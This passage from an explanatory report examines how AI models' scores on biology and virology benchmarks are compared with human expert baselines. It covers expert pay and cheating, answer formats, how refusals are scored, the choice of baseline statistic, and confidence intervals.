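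The ban on consulting colleagues deserves more attention than it gets. The SecureBio virologist who wrote up the test recalls that much of his PhD lab work involved asking several colleagues for advice, often people who had worked with a particular technique for years. An expert who can't ask anyone is working under unusual conditions. If the test allowed one phone call, scores would probably rise, and the result would be closer to how labs solve such problems. But the baseline would then measure the expert's contacts as well as the expert, and it would be harder to say whose expertise the model had matched.

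### Pay and effort

Testers worry that experts won't try very hard, and pay is the obvious remedy. The best evidence on whether it works comes from outside biology. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people work with AI models, recruited workers online and ran one pilot without rewards for correct answers and another with them. Average accuracy on maths questions was higher with rewards in 19 of 27 comparisons, against the 13 or 14 expected if rewards made no difference. The researchers describe the improvement as small, and a virologist may not respond to a bonus as an online worker does.

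The PhDs whose scores serve as the expert baseline in ABC-Bench received $200 for each finished task, with no bonus for doing well. That is about $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours. Zhang and colleagues paid $50 an hour to their beginners with programming skills, some of whom worked on the same three tasks. Liu and colleagues think that differences in motivation probably explain part of the wide spread in their experts' scores.

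McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a good report with an invented panel of 15 experts, who earn $200 an hour plus bonuses of up to $200 for high scores. In a survey afterwards, 14 of them rate their own effort at eight out of ten or higher. A survey like this costs almost nothing, but participants who have just been paid may be reluctant to admit that they didn't try, and their answers are easier to fake than the time they spent on each question.

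Bonuses call for care because they also reward cheating. Zhang and colleagues paid by the hour, with nothing extra for right answers, and argue that their participants therefore had little reason to break the ban on AI. *ChatBench* reports no sign of cheating when rewards were introduced, so the danger may be modest. But a virologist working alone at home, with a bonus at stake and a chatbot that outscores most virologists, has more temptation to cheat than someone answering school-level maths questions.

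McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated panel can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a low human score is easy to beat. A developer that treats a score above the experts' as a reason for caution will then be more cautious than it needs to be. Experts who cheat by using AI raise the baseline instead, so the model may look less dangerous than it is because it scored below people who partly copied from another model.

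### Whether to let experts use AI

After SecureBio finished its virology test, it asked some of the participants whether they used language models in their work. None said they did, though almost all expected that a model as good as they were would greatly speed up their research. Banning AI in the spring of 2025 therefore changed little about how these virologists worked. By late 2026, many experts will have AI tools open all day, and a ban will mean testing them without part of their normal equipment.

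The effect is likely to be greatest on tests like ABC-Bench. A biologist who has written Python with an AI assistant for two years would meet the entry requirement of two years' experience, but may be rusty without the assistant or may never have learned to code without it. If biologists who use AI lose some of their unaided skill, the human baseline will fall over the years, and models will appear to pull ahead faster than they really do.

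Letting experts use AI creates a bigger problem. Beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.7% on the virology questions with AI and 5.1% without it, and those with AI scored higher than the unaided experts. Most of that improvement came from the models. Experts with AI would presumably score higher still, but nobody could tell how much of the result came from their expertise. The score would also depend on which models were available that month, so the baseline would lose the stability that makes human scores useful.

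Giving experts access to AI doesn't guarantee a high score. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while beginners who could consult several models scored 25.3%. About half of the participants with AI were unsure what to believe when the models gave different answers, and participants generally got less out of the models than they could have. Experts might judge the models' answers better, or they might overrule correct answers because they trust their own experience. Either way, the score would partly measure skill at working with AI.

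For these reasons, experts in the main baseline group should work without AI. This also fits OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which is based on what a model adds to the tools of 2021, before chatbots of this kind were available. A developer that wants to know what a new model adds to the tools experts have today should keep this baseline, test a second group with those tools, and report the two scores separately.

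### Catching banned use

A ban is worth little if nobody enforces it. Liu and colleagues used two checks. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has a feature that takes screenshots of the worker's screen, and the researchers also compared the submissions by hand with answers that AI models had written. (The use of Upwork suggests that they hired at least some of the experts there, and biologists who sell their time by the task may differ from those who attend virology conferences.)

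Both checks can miss cheating. Screenshots don't show whether an expert is using a phone. Comparing answers works quite well for long programs, where an odd variable name or unusual structure can reveal the source, but it can't show that a virologist copied multiple-choice answers from a chatbot. Multiple-choice tests therefore need closer supervision than coding tasks, and most of the biology tests in these reports are multiple choice.

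Zhang and colleagues relied more on the setting. Most participants in the written tasks were staff who came in person. The researchers gave each test a code name so that participants couldn't easily look it up, and recorded every request to the AI models on their own platform. They still couldn't rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere. Google now puts an AI-written summary above many of its search results, so participants without AI had to switch to its "Web" tab, which leaves the summary out. An instruction to "use the internet but not AI" is too vague unless it covers these summaries.

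Testers can monitor a model far more closely than a person. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that models could browse the web during the virology test. OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a program to flag possible cheating in each model's browsing records, and had people review every flagged case. Checking a human expert as closely would require a supervised room and a locked-down computer, which would put off many of the busy specialists testers most want.

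The scores are some evidence that most participants did not cheat by using AI. Every model that attempted ABC-Bench's DNA-fragment task averaged at least 70%, not counting refusals, while seven of the twelve experts scored about zero, which suggests that those seven did not get their answers from AI. The beginners' score of 5.1% on the virology test likewise makes widespread cheating very unlikely. This evidence does not cover the few people with the highest scores, so a tester with limited time should check their work first.

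### A broad panel or a narrow one

Expert panels can range from people with any biology PhD to people who perform the procedures the test covers. A broad panel is much easier to recruit and can be large enough to give a stable average, whereas only a few dozen people worldwide may specialise in a given technique. AI Frontiers puts the number of virologists from top programmes at only a few hundred, and a test may need people from a small subset of them.

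AI Frontiers also argues that setting the baseline too high is unsafe. A working virologist already knows enough to do serious harm, yet many virologists score below today's best models. A developer that worries only about models that beat the top specialists would, by the same rule, treat most virologists as harmless. Testing a broad panel of experts gives a lower baseline, so the developer gets an earlier warning.

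The argument for the narrow panel is that the tests cover unwritten practical knowledge, and a PhD in plant genetics provides little of what work with viruses requires. If a model beats a mixed group of biologists on virology questions, the result may show only that most biologists lack expertise in virology. Liu and colleagues claim only that models can match or beat many members of a group expected to do well, which is about as much as a broad panel can support.

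The specialist panel is the better choice for any claim that a model "exceeds experts". Readers will take "experts" to mean people who know the subject, and a footnote about PhDs can't correct that impression. The safety argument is a good reason to act before a model reaches the specialists' level, but a developer can do that by setting its threshold below their score instead of recruiting a panel that knows less.

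Where the budget allows, a tester can get most of the benefit of both by recruiting broadly and recording each person's field, years of lab experience and recent experience with each technique. McCaslin and colleagues' made-up example report does something similar. Its microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions outside their specialty. With real figures like these, readers could see how much the expert score depends on who counts as an expert. The tester would need enough specialists in each field for their average to be reliable, though, and a panel of 12 that covers four fields has about three in each.

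## Matching the human test to the model's test

Comparing a model's score with that of a well-run human panel is still misleading if the model took a different test. This happens easily because developers often run the model themselves but take the human score from someone else's paper, written a year earlier. The two tests can have the same name and still differ in answer format, questions, images, tools, number of attempts, grader or treatment of refusals. Some of these differences can double a model's apparent lead over experts, while others hardly matter.

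### Single-select against multiple-response

OpenAI tested o3 in April 2025 on the single-select form of the virology test, where it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later ran both models on the multiple-response form, which it recommends. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on that form and o1 scored 35%. The virologists' average of 22.1% also comes from the multiple-response form.

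| Comparison | o3 | o1 | Human average | o3's lead | o1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on single-select | 59% | 59% | 40% | 19 points | 19 points |
| Everyone on multiple-response | 44% | 35% | 22.1% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Models on single-select, humans on multiple-response | 59% | 59% | 22.1% | 37 points | 37 points |

A reader who puts the 59% from OpenAI's report beside the 22.1% from SecureBio's paper gets the bottom row, where the lead is far bigger than in either fair comparison. (The 40% is less solid than the 22.1%, since OpenAI doesn't describe the people behind it.)

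Reed and colleagues' redrawn chart has this mismatch, since it compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on an easier format with the experts' score on the multiple-response format. SecureBio had also tested Gemini on the multiple-response format, where it scored 37.6%, about 15 points above the average virologist. The mismatch therefore exaggerated a lead that Gemini did have.

The easier format also hid progress between models. o3 scores nine points higher than o1 on the multiple-response version but looks no better on single-select. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have been close to the highest score the single-select version allows.

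### What guessing adds

Part of the gap between the formats comes from lucky guesses. Suppose someone knows the answers to a quarter of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. If each question has five options and one is right, the expected score is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 40\%$$

On multiple-response questions with five statements, where a blind guess succeeds one time in 31, the same person scores

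$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{31} \approx 27\%$$

Each question on the real virology test has four to ten statements, and the chance of guessing the answer correctly falls from about 7% with four statements to 0.1% with ten.

The sum also works backwards. If *S* is the score and *g* is the chance that a blind guess is right, the share of questions the person actually knew is

$$K = \frac{S - g}{1 - g}$$

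With five options, this correction for guessing turns o3's 59% into 49% and the human 40% into 25%. The lead grows from 19 points to 24, because the side that knows less has more questions to guess at and gains more from luck. On the multiple-response form with five statements, 44% becomes 42% and 22.1% becomes 20%, so the correction hardly matters. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of options in its single-select version. With four instead of five, the corrected scores would be 45% and 20%.)

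After the correction, the two formats give fairly similar scores for o3 (49% and 42%) and for people (25% and 20%), but not for o1 (49% and 33%). The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or has no idea, but test-takers often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out three of five options has an even chance on a single-select question, but on a multiple-response question it has to judge every statement, so ruling out the obvious ones isn't enough.

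The all-or-nothing rule for multiple-response questions also magnifies small differences in skill. If every question has seven statements and mistakes on them are independent, someone who judges 81% of statements correctly gets 23% of questions right, and someone who judges 89% correctly gets 44% right. The average virologist and o3 scored roughly 23% and 44%. On these assumptions, o3 is only eight percentage points better at judging a statement, so its doubled score doesn't mean it is twice as skilled. It still outperforms the average virologist, since the same rule applies to both.

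### ProtocolQA, rewritten

FutureHouse's experts, who could search the web, averaged about 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, while OpenAI's panel had a consensus score of 54% on the open-ended version.

Guessing explains little of the drop from 79% to 54%, since correcting for it with five options only lowers the 79% to 74%. Multiple-choice questions probably help more by listing the right fix, so the scientist has to recognise it rather than think of it. The drop is also larger than it looks, because FutureHouse's 79% is an average and OpenAI's 54% is a consensus. OpenAI's median of 42% is a closer match for an average, and using it makes the drop 37 points, not 25.

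The question format also affects how the models compare with experts. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on the multiple-choice version in 2024, about the same as the experts. In the o3 report the following spring, every model scored below the experts' 54% on the open-ended version. Anyone who compared the two reports without noticing the change in format would conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse relative to scientists.

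OpenAI was right to test people again after it changed the questions. Reed and colleagues also praise the o3 report for explaining the change clearly.

### Different questions under one name

The virology test has appeared in at least three sizes.

| Edition | Questions | With an image | Text only | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's 2025 paper | 322 | 221 | 101 | 22.1%, each expert on a tailored subset |
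| OpenAI's reports from o3 to GPT-5.5 | 350 | Not stated | Not stated | 40% on single-select, later 22.1% |
| VCT-V2, July 2026 | 279 | 172 | 107 | 21.1% on the text-only questions |

Suppose the 322 questions are all among the 350, which is only roughly true, and a model gets half of the 350 right, or 175. If it got all 28 extra questions right, it would have 147 of the 322, or 46%. If it got all 28 wrong, it would have 175 of the 322, or 54%. The extra questions can therefore move its score by about four points either way, which could change the result of a close comparison but not erase a 30-point lead.

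The newest edition, VCT-V2, has changed more, but the change seems to make little difference to Astra's score. OpenAI reports that SecureBio measured the model at 57.8% on the older edition and 57.7% on VCT-V2. Virologists might still find one edition harder than the other, so the new edition needs its own human score.

Reflection had a further problem because it tested its Beam model only on the questions without images. It correctly compared Beam's 52% with the experts' 21.1% on text-only questions rather than with their score on a full test, though using the full-test score would have changed the gap by only a point. But virologists often work out what went wrong by looking at a photograph of a gel or a dish of cells. Leaving out such pictures improves the score of a model that reads them poorly, so Reflection limits its conclusion to the text-only questions.

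Even when experts and models take the same edition of a test, they may not answer the same questions. Each virologist had answered only a tailored subset, so SecureBio compared each model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions. o3 beat 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%, and a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. Claude scored 33.6% on the whole test, higher than the 30.8% of the expert at the 78th percentile, so matching the questions seems to have lowered its ranking by a few places.

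### Tools and attempts

SecureBio's virologists could search the web, so a model that can browse is the closer match, unless it finds the test's answers online. Where OpenAI suspects this problem, which it calls contamination, it prefers to plot only models without browsing. The unpublished tacit-knowledge test is a useful check because its answers aren't online. On that test, browsing raised o3's score by 7% and didn't help the smaller o4-mini, so some of the benefit of browsing appears to come from research rather than from finding the answers.

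Specialised software can also matter. FutureHouse's experts scored 60% on a test of DNA cloning problems that they needed such software to solve. o1-preview scored 39.4% without it, so the gap of about 20 points could be due to a lack of knowledge or a lack of software. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and saw no clear effect on their cloning scores. The missing software was therefore probably not the main problem, though the models may have needed more practice with it.

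Testers can also report a model's score with and without its usual software. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored about 68% on World-Class Biology without Codex, OpenAI's software for running commands and using tools. The headline score, with Codex, was also 68%, so the software made little difference on that test.

Models usually take a biology test several times, while a person takes it once. This is harmless when the tester averages the runs, as Reflection does with three and SecureBio with ten or more, since averaging only makes the score steadier. Taking the best run is another matter. On ABC-Bench's DNA-fragment task, Beam succeeded in 82% of its attempts, but it solved 100% of the problems at least once in three tries. On the task of getting a DNA order past screening, its average was 27.9% and its best-of-three score was 51.6%. The human experts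 handed in one piece of work per task, so only Beam's averages belong beside theirs. (Cyber tests, where an attacker really can try again, need separate treatment.)

### Who marks the answers

Unlike multiple-choice answers, open-ended ones have no key, so somebody has to judge them. On World-Class Biology, Reflection used a jury of three language models that voted on each answer. The human average for that test came from SecureBio, and if SecureBio marked the biologists more strictly than the jury marked Beam, some of Beam's lead comes from lenient marking. The three jurors were also among the thirteen models that Reflection compared, so they marked their own answers. Beam wasn't a juror, and it leads the human average by 24 points, so the marking would have to differ a great deal to account for all of it. If the result were closer, the fair method would be to mix the human and model answers,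 remove anything that identifies the writer, and give them all to one grader.

The way formatting errors are handled can also favour one side. Reflection noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking program treat a clear choice as missing. Reflection removed the sign for every model. Liu and colleagues corrected bad indentation in the experts' code. SecureBio observed GPT-5.5 making indentation errors on the same benchmark but doesn't mention correcting them. If it didn't, the experts were marked more leniently than the model.

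### Refusals

People rarely refuse a test question on principle, but models often do. If a model gets a share *c* of all the questions right and refuses a share *r*, its score with refusals counted as wrong, counted as right or left out is, respectively,

$$c, \qquad c + r, \qquad \frac{c}{1 - r}$$

OpenAI publishes *c* and *c* + *r* for Astra, so readers can calculate the share refused and the score excluding refusals.

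| Test | Share refused | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | OpenAI's human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 7% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 4% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 27% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 15% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test is the only one where the treatment of refusals determines the outcome of the comparison with experts. It also had the narrowest margin in the GPT-5.5 report, with GPT-5.5 Pro scoring 81.67%, one question better than the experts' 80%. OpenAI doesn't state how many of the model's 49 successes were refusals. Counting one refusal as a failure would leave the model level with the experts, and counting two would put it behind them.

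Leaving refusals out of the score makes it unreliable when a model refuses a lot. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's human-pathogen test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. That score rests on fewer than one question in ten, and the questions a model answers may be easier than those it refuses. Counting refusals as correct would be worse, because Opus 4 would then score over 90% from refusals alone.

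It isn't obvious what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the DNA-screening task, but SecureBio found that it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On one protein-design task, every run included a stated refusal, yet the model still earned marks. If a tester labels such answers as refusals and scores refusals as correct, a partly correct answer gets full credit.

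It is better to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. OpenAI does this for several tests tied to its Critical threshold in biology, but for the four tests with expert baselines it reports the adjusted scores in the table. A helpful-only version may differ from the ordinary model in more than its willingness to answer. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and ordinary Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect. On a test of how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher. These differences are much smaller than the 27-point difference that refusals make on the tacit-knowledge test.

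### Which differences are harmless

Developers can fairly reply that a model and a virologist will never take identical tests. A model reads a long procedure in seconds and doesn't get tired or bored, and it would be unreasonable to limit a virologist to ten seconds per question to match it. Taking away a model's tools because the experts lacked them might be dangerous, since the test is meant to find out what the model could do for attackers, who would have those tools.

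This argument holds for working conditions, but not for the questions or the marking. A model doesn't need a different answer format or a more generous rule for blank answers just because it is a machine. The questions, format and marking should therefore be the same for both sides, while each side works with its normal equipment and the developer discloses the differences. Differences in speed, typing conventions and the number of runs averaged then don't distort the comparison. Web access distorts it little if both sides have it and the tester has blocked the model from finding the answers.

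Other mismatches are harmless because they favor the side that lost. SecureBio's tailored subsets help the virologists, so they can't explain the lead of a model that answers every question and still outscores them. By contrast, Gemini's easier format helped the model, so its win in the redrawn chart was weak evidence until SecureBio's result on the harder format confirmed it. Similarly, if OpenAI's scientists had web search for ProtocolQA and a losing model didn't, part of the model's shortfall might disappear once it could browse.

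### Repairing a mismatch

Running a model again is cheap compared with recruiting another panel, so the usual repair is to move the model to the test that people took. OpenAI did this for Astra when it switched to SecureBio's 322 questions and recommended scoring. The full repair has five steps:

1. List the questions that each side answered and keep only the ones they have in common.
2. Check the answer format. If it differs, run the model again in the format that the people used.
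3. Mark both sets of answers by one rule, with the same treatment for a person's blanks and a model's refusals. For open-ended answers, use one grader who can't tell who wrote what.
4. Compare the model with each expert on that expert's own questions, then count how many experts it beats.
5. Publish the original scores beside the new ones, with the number of questions that remain.

Comparing the model and the expert on the same questions can change which one scores higher. Suppose a model scores 45% on a hundred questions, and a biologist scores 50% on the forty that suit her expertise. If the model got 22 of those forty right, it scored 55% on them, which is better than her score.

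Some mismatches can't be fixed afterwards. If a developer has kept only total scores, nobody can pick out the questions that both the humans and the model answered. A single-select record can't be converted into a multiple-response one, because choosing one letter doesn't show how the person would have judged each of the other statements. Correcting for guessing doesn't solve this, since it still left o1's scores on the two formats 16 points apart. Converting in the other direction is a little easier, because a multiple-response record contains a judgement on every statement. A tester who has kept the answers can at least re-mark both sides with partial credit.

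The gap between the two ProtocolQA scores can't be explained from existing data, because both the panel and the format changed. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to give one group of scientists half the questions as multiple choice and the other half as open-ended, then swap the formats for a second group. Until then, a model's open-ended score shouldn't appear on a chart with the 79%, even with a footnote.

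## Choosing the expert score to beat and testing the lead

After the model and the experts have taken the same test, the developer has one score for the model and a list of scores for the experts. That list has to be reduced to a single score to beat. The choice of score often determines whether the model "exceeds experts", and most of these panels are small enough that chance can also change the result.

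### Twelve invented experts

Suppose twelve experts answer the same 100 questions and score 12%, 15%, 18%, 20%, 22%, 24%, 27%, 30%, 33%, 36%, 40% and 55%. A model scores 31%. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Statistic | What it is | Question it answers | Value here | Model at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The scores added up and divided by twelve | How do these experts do on average? | 27.7% | Above |
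| Median | The midpoint of the ranked scores | Does the model beat a typical expert? | 25.5% | Above |
| 80th percentile | The score that four-fifths of the experts fall below | Does it beat a strong expert? | About 35.4% | Below |
| Best expert | The highest individual score | Does it beat everyone in the panel? | 55% | Below |
| Best attempt per task | The best result on each task, whoever achieved it | Can it do whatever at least one expert can do? | At least 55% | Below |
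| Consensus | The score of the group's joint answers | Does it beat the experts as a team? | Depends on the answers | Unknown |
| Share of experts beaten | The fraction of experts who score lower than the model | How many of these people does it outscore? | 8 of 12, or 67% | – |

As with the five invented biologists earlier, whether the model beats the experts depends on the statistic used. It scores above their mean and median, but below their 80th percentile and best score.

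One outlier affects some statistics much more than others. Without the expert who scored 55%, the best score falls to 40%, the mean to 25.2% and the 80th percentile to 33%, while the median falls only to 24%. The median is attractive because it is stable, but it can also be very easy to beat. On ABC-Bench's DNA-fragment task, seven of the twelve experts scored about zero, so a model could beat the median expert by getting almost anything right.

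With so few people, a percentile usually falls between two people's scores, and textbooks give different rules for calculating it. The 35.4% is four-fifths of the way from the ninth score (33%) to the tenth (36%). Two other common rules give 36% and 37.6%, so a model at 37% would pass under two rules and fail under the third. OpenAI reports an 80th percentile of 36.4% for its twelve experts on TroubleshootingBench without giving the rule. No whole number of right answers out of 156 comes to 36.4%, so OpenAI probably interpolated between two scores, gave partial credit or had each expert answer only some of the questions.

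The best score has a different weakness in that it rises with the size of the panel. On average, the best of *n* randomly chosen experts scores higher than *n*/(*n* + 1) of the profession, or 92% for a panel of 12 and 97% for a panel of 36. A developer that tests more experts therefore sets its model a harder target, even if those experts are no more skilled on average.

Readers can apply their own standard to the share of experts beaten, such as more than 50% if they care about typical experts or more than 80% if they care about strong ones. But the share doesn't reflect the size of each win. The model's one-point win over the expert who scored 30% counts as much as its 19-point win over the expert who scored 12%.

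### The best attempt at each task

A best-attempt baseline takes the best human result on each task, so it can be higher than any one expert's score. If two people each solve a different five of the ten tasks, the best individual score is 50% but the best-attempt score is 100%. The baseline suits a developer that wants to know whether any human can do what the model does, but it is a poor guide to what one hired expert could do.

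In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this baseline to test how well models plan machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human attempt. By this measure, the strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the humans. If each expert took one task, there were three attempts per task on average, and the best of three should outrank about 75% of what such experts would produce, which is far from the best in the world.

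Anthropic applied a similar rule to BioMysteryBench, its set of 99 bioinformatics problems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic gave each problem to up to five experts and called it "human-solvable" if at least one of them found the answer. Experts solved 76 problems and failed to solve the other 23. The best-attempt score is by definition 100% on the first group and zero on the second, which makes it 77% overall.

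Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 82.6% on the solvable problems and 29.6% on the rest, or about 70% overall. That is below the panel's best attempts, so Anthropic's claim that Claude matches human experts on the solvable problems presumably rests on a comparison with individuals. The experts score zero on the remaining problems only because Anthropic grouped together the problems they had failed. A sixth expert might have solved some of them, so the 29.6% doesn't establish that the model is superhuman.

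### Pooling answers

A consensus baseline needs a rule for combining several answers into one, and the rule can matter as much as the people. If five experts each have an independent 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time. With nineteen such experts, it is right 19% of the time. Experts can do worse than chance in this way when a false statement looks true to anyone trained in the field. If each expert's chance is 60% instead, a vote of nineteen is right 81% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever tendency the members already have, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

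Pooling can raise the score on open-ended questions because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the same five experts, each still right 40% of the time, write out their diagnoses, and no two wrong diagnoses agree. Two correct answers are then enough to win the vote, and at least two of the five experts are correct 66% of the time. Pooling therefore raises the score from 40% to 66%, whereas it lowered the score to 32% on yes-or-no questions. The gain disappears if most of the experts who miss a question give the same wrong answer, because that answer can then win the vote.

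On multiple-response questions, a group's score also depends on whether its members vote on whole answers or on each statement. Under the assumptions used earlier for the virology test, with seven statements per question, a virologist who judges 81% of statements correctly gets 23% of questions right. Three such virologists voting on each statement would judge 91% of statements correctly and get 50% of questions right, which is more than OpenAI's o3 scored. This estimate is generous because virologists trained on the same textbooks will share some mistakes. Still, a model that outscores nearly every individual virologist could conceivably lose to three of them voting together.

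Experts can also discuss a question as a group. If one person who knows the answer always persuades the others, five experts who each score 40% would together score 92%, the chance that at least one of them knows it. But a confident senior colleague can also persuade the group to drop the right answer, so the score from a discussion could be almost anything.

Neither the GPT-5.5 report nor OpenAI's *deep research system card*, an earlier report on a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long answers, explains how OpenAI formed its consensus scores of 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on the tacit-knowledge test. Readers can't work out the rule from the ProtocolQA figures either. If nineteen scientists were each right 42% of the time, and their mistakes were independent and spread across different wrong answers, picking the most common answer would give a consensus score of almost 100%. Requiring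 more than half of them to agree on the right answer would give about 24%. The actual 54% lies between these figures, and either a strict rule or a set of questions that nearly everyone misses could explain it.

Whether a model beats the expert score can depend on whether that score is a consensus or a percentile. OpenAI reports that the deep research models scored 68% and 72% on the tacit-knowledge test, above the 80th-percentile expert but below the consensus.

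### How far a different panel could move the baseline

If a developer recruited twelve other people with the same qualifications, it would get a different baseline. For a mean, the standard error measures how much the result would typically vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for AI tests, and the basic one works for people as well:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

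Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual scores, a measure of their spread around the mean, and *n* is the number of people. The invented panel has a standard deviation of 12.1 points, so the standard error of its mean is 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a panel of this size, it extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the mean, from 20% to 35%. The model's 31% is above the panel's mean but inside this range, so the true mean for such experts could be higher than the model's score.

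OpenAI hasn't published individual scores for its nineteen ProtocolQA scientists, so anyone calculating a standard error has to assume a standard deviation. OpenAI first gave a median of 42% and now calls the 54% figure the 80th percentile. If that label is right and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 14 points.

| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error of the mean, 19 people | 95% interval |
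|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.3 points | ±4.8 points |
| 15 points | 3.4 points | ±7.2 points |
| 20 points | 4.6 points | ±9.6 points |

With a standard deviation of 15 points, a mean of 42% would have an interval from 35% to 49%. OpenAI's 42% is a median, so its interval would be about a quarter wider if the scores are bell-shaped. Astra scored between 41% and 45%, depending on how OpenAI counted the model's refusals, so the panel is too small to show whether Astra is better or worse than the typical scientist.

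High percentiles are harder to pin down than means because few people score near them. Each randomly chosen expert has an 80% chance of falling below the profession's true 80th percentile. All twelve members of a panel fall below it with probability 0.8^12, or about 7%, and in that case even the highest score in the panel is too low. The entire range from the lowest score to the highest therefore contains the true 80th percentile only

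$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 93\%$$

of the time. (The chance that all twelve are above it is negligible.) A panel needs at least 14 people before this range reaches 95%.

The range for the invented panel runs from 12% to 55%, but the narrower range from the seventh score to the twelfth, 27% to 55%, still contains the true percentile 91% of the time. So the developer's 35.4% is an estimate of a value somewhere between 27% and 55%, and the model's 31% may be above or below that value. OpenAI's 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench is the same percentile from a panel of the same size. With 36 experts, as on the virology test, the range from the 24th score to the 34th contains the true percentile about 97% of the time. That is more reliable, but the range still covers nearly a third of the panel.

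These calculations assume that the experts are a random sample of their profession. Real panels consist of people who answered an email or wanted freelance work, and no formula corrects for that selection.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish an uncertainty measure for the human score and a reason for choosing the statistic. In their made-up example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. That interval is about 20 points wide, which is roughly as precise as a sample of 15 people allows. OpenAI gives no interval for any of the four expert baselines in the GPT-5.5 report, and such intervals are rare in AI testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found statistical testing of any kind in only 16% of them. OpenAI still runs ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which both appear in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System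 Card Addendum* (2026), so intervals for these baselines would be useful now.

### Luck in the questions

The questions are a sample too, since the test's writers could have come up with a hundred others. Miller treats them as random draws from a much larger pool. If a test-taker gets a share *p* of *n* right-or-wrong questions correct, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Astra scored 48.4% on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, with a standard error of 4.0 points. Its score is 12 points, or three standard errors, above the experts' 36.4%, which would normally count as a clear result.

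But the 156 questions come in groups of three, each about the same lab procedure, and a model that knows the procedure well is likely to get all three right. For tests like this, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results are within each group. If the three answers in a group were always all right or all wrong, the test would in effect have only 52 independent questions, and the standard error would rise to 6.9 points. Astra's lead would then be 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual requirement of 1.96. The correct standard error is probably between 6.9 points and the figure that treats all 156 questions as independent. On three tests that Miller checked with real models, the clustered standard error was between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the unclustered one.

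Running the model more times reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) only up to a point, because the questions stay the same. In Miller's worked example, a second run removes a third of the variance, and even unlimited runs remove only two-thirds.

Counting how many tests a model passes can also mislead a developer. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model outscores another on two of three tests. It leads by about three points on each, but neither lead is statistically significant, and one is on a coding test with only 164 questions. It trails by 2.5 points on the third, a maths test with 5,000 questions, and that difference is significant, so the stronger evidence favours the model with fewer wins.

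### Resampling people and questions together

A fair interval for the model's lead has to allow for both sources of luck at once. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied data of this shape, mainly with customers rating films in mind. Experts answering questions form the same kind of table. Each result is the sum of four parts:

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The first part, μ, is the overall average. Then *a* is how much better or worse than average expert *i* is, *b* is how easy question *j* is, and ε is everything else, such as an expert having met this exact problem last month. If *P* experts all answer the same *Q* questions, the variance of their average score is

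$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PQ}$$

where the three σ² terms are the variances of the experts' skill, the questions' difficulty and the remainder.

Suppose twelve experts each answer the same 100 questions, and the standard deviations are 12 points for skill, 25 for difficulty and 35 for the remaining variation. The standard error of the average is then 4.4 points. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 4.0, while doubling the number of experts would reduce it to 3.6, so in this example the tester should spend any spare money on more experts.

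In practice nobody knows these variances, so statisticians often use a bootstrap, which means redrawing from the data at random many times to see how much the result changes. Owen's version draws people and questions separately. Applied to a model's lead over experts, it goes like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each expert and a column for each question.
2. Draw twelve rows at random, replacing each one before the next draw, so that some experts appear twice and others not at all.
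3. Draw 100 columns in the same way.
4. Calculate the expert statistic from the redrawn table and the model's score on the redrawn questions, then subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the lead.

If an expert is drawn twice and a question three times, that expert's answer to the question is counted six times; *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives a similar example. The model and the experts are always scored on the same redrawn questions, so a hard batch lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. If the interval for that difference includes zero, the data don't establish that the model is ahead.

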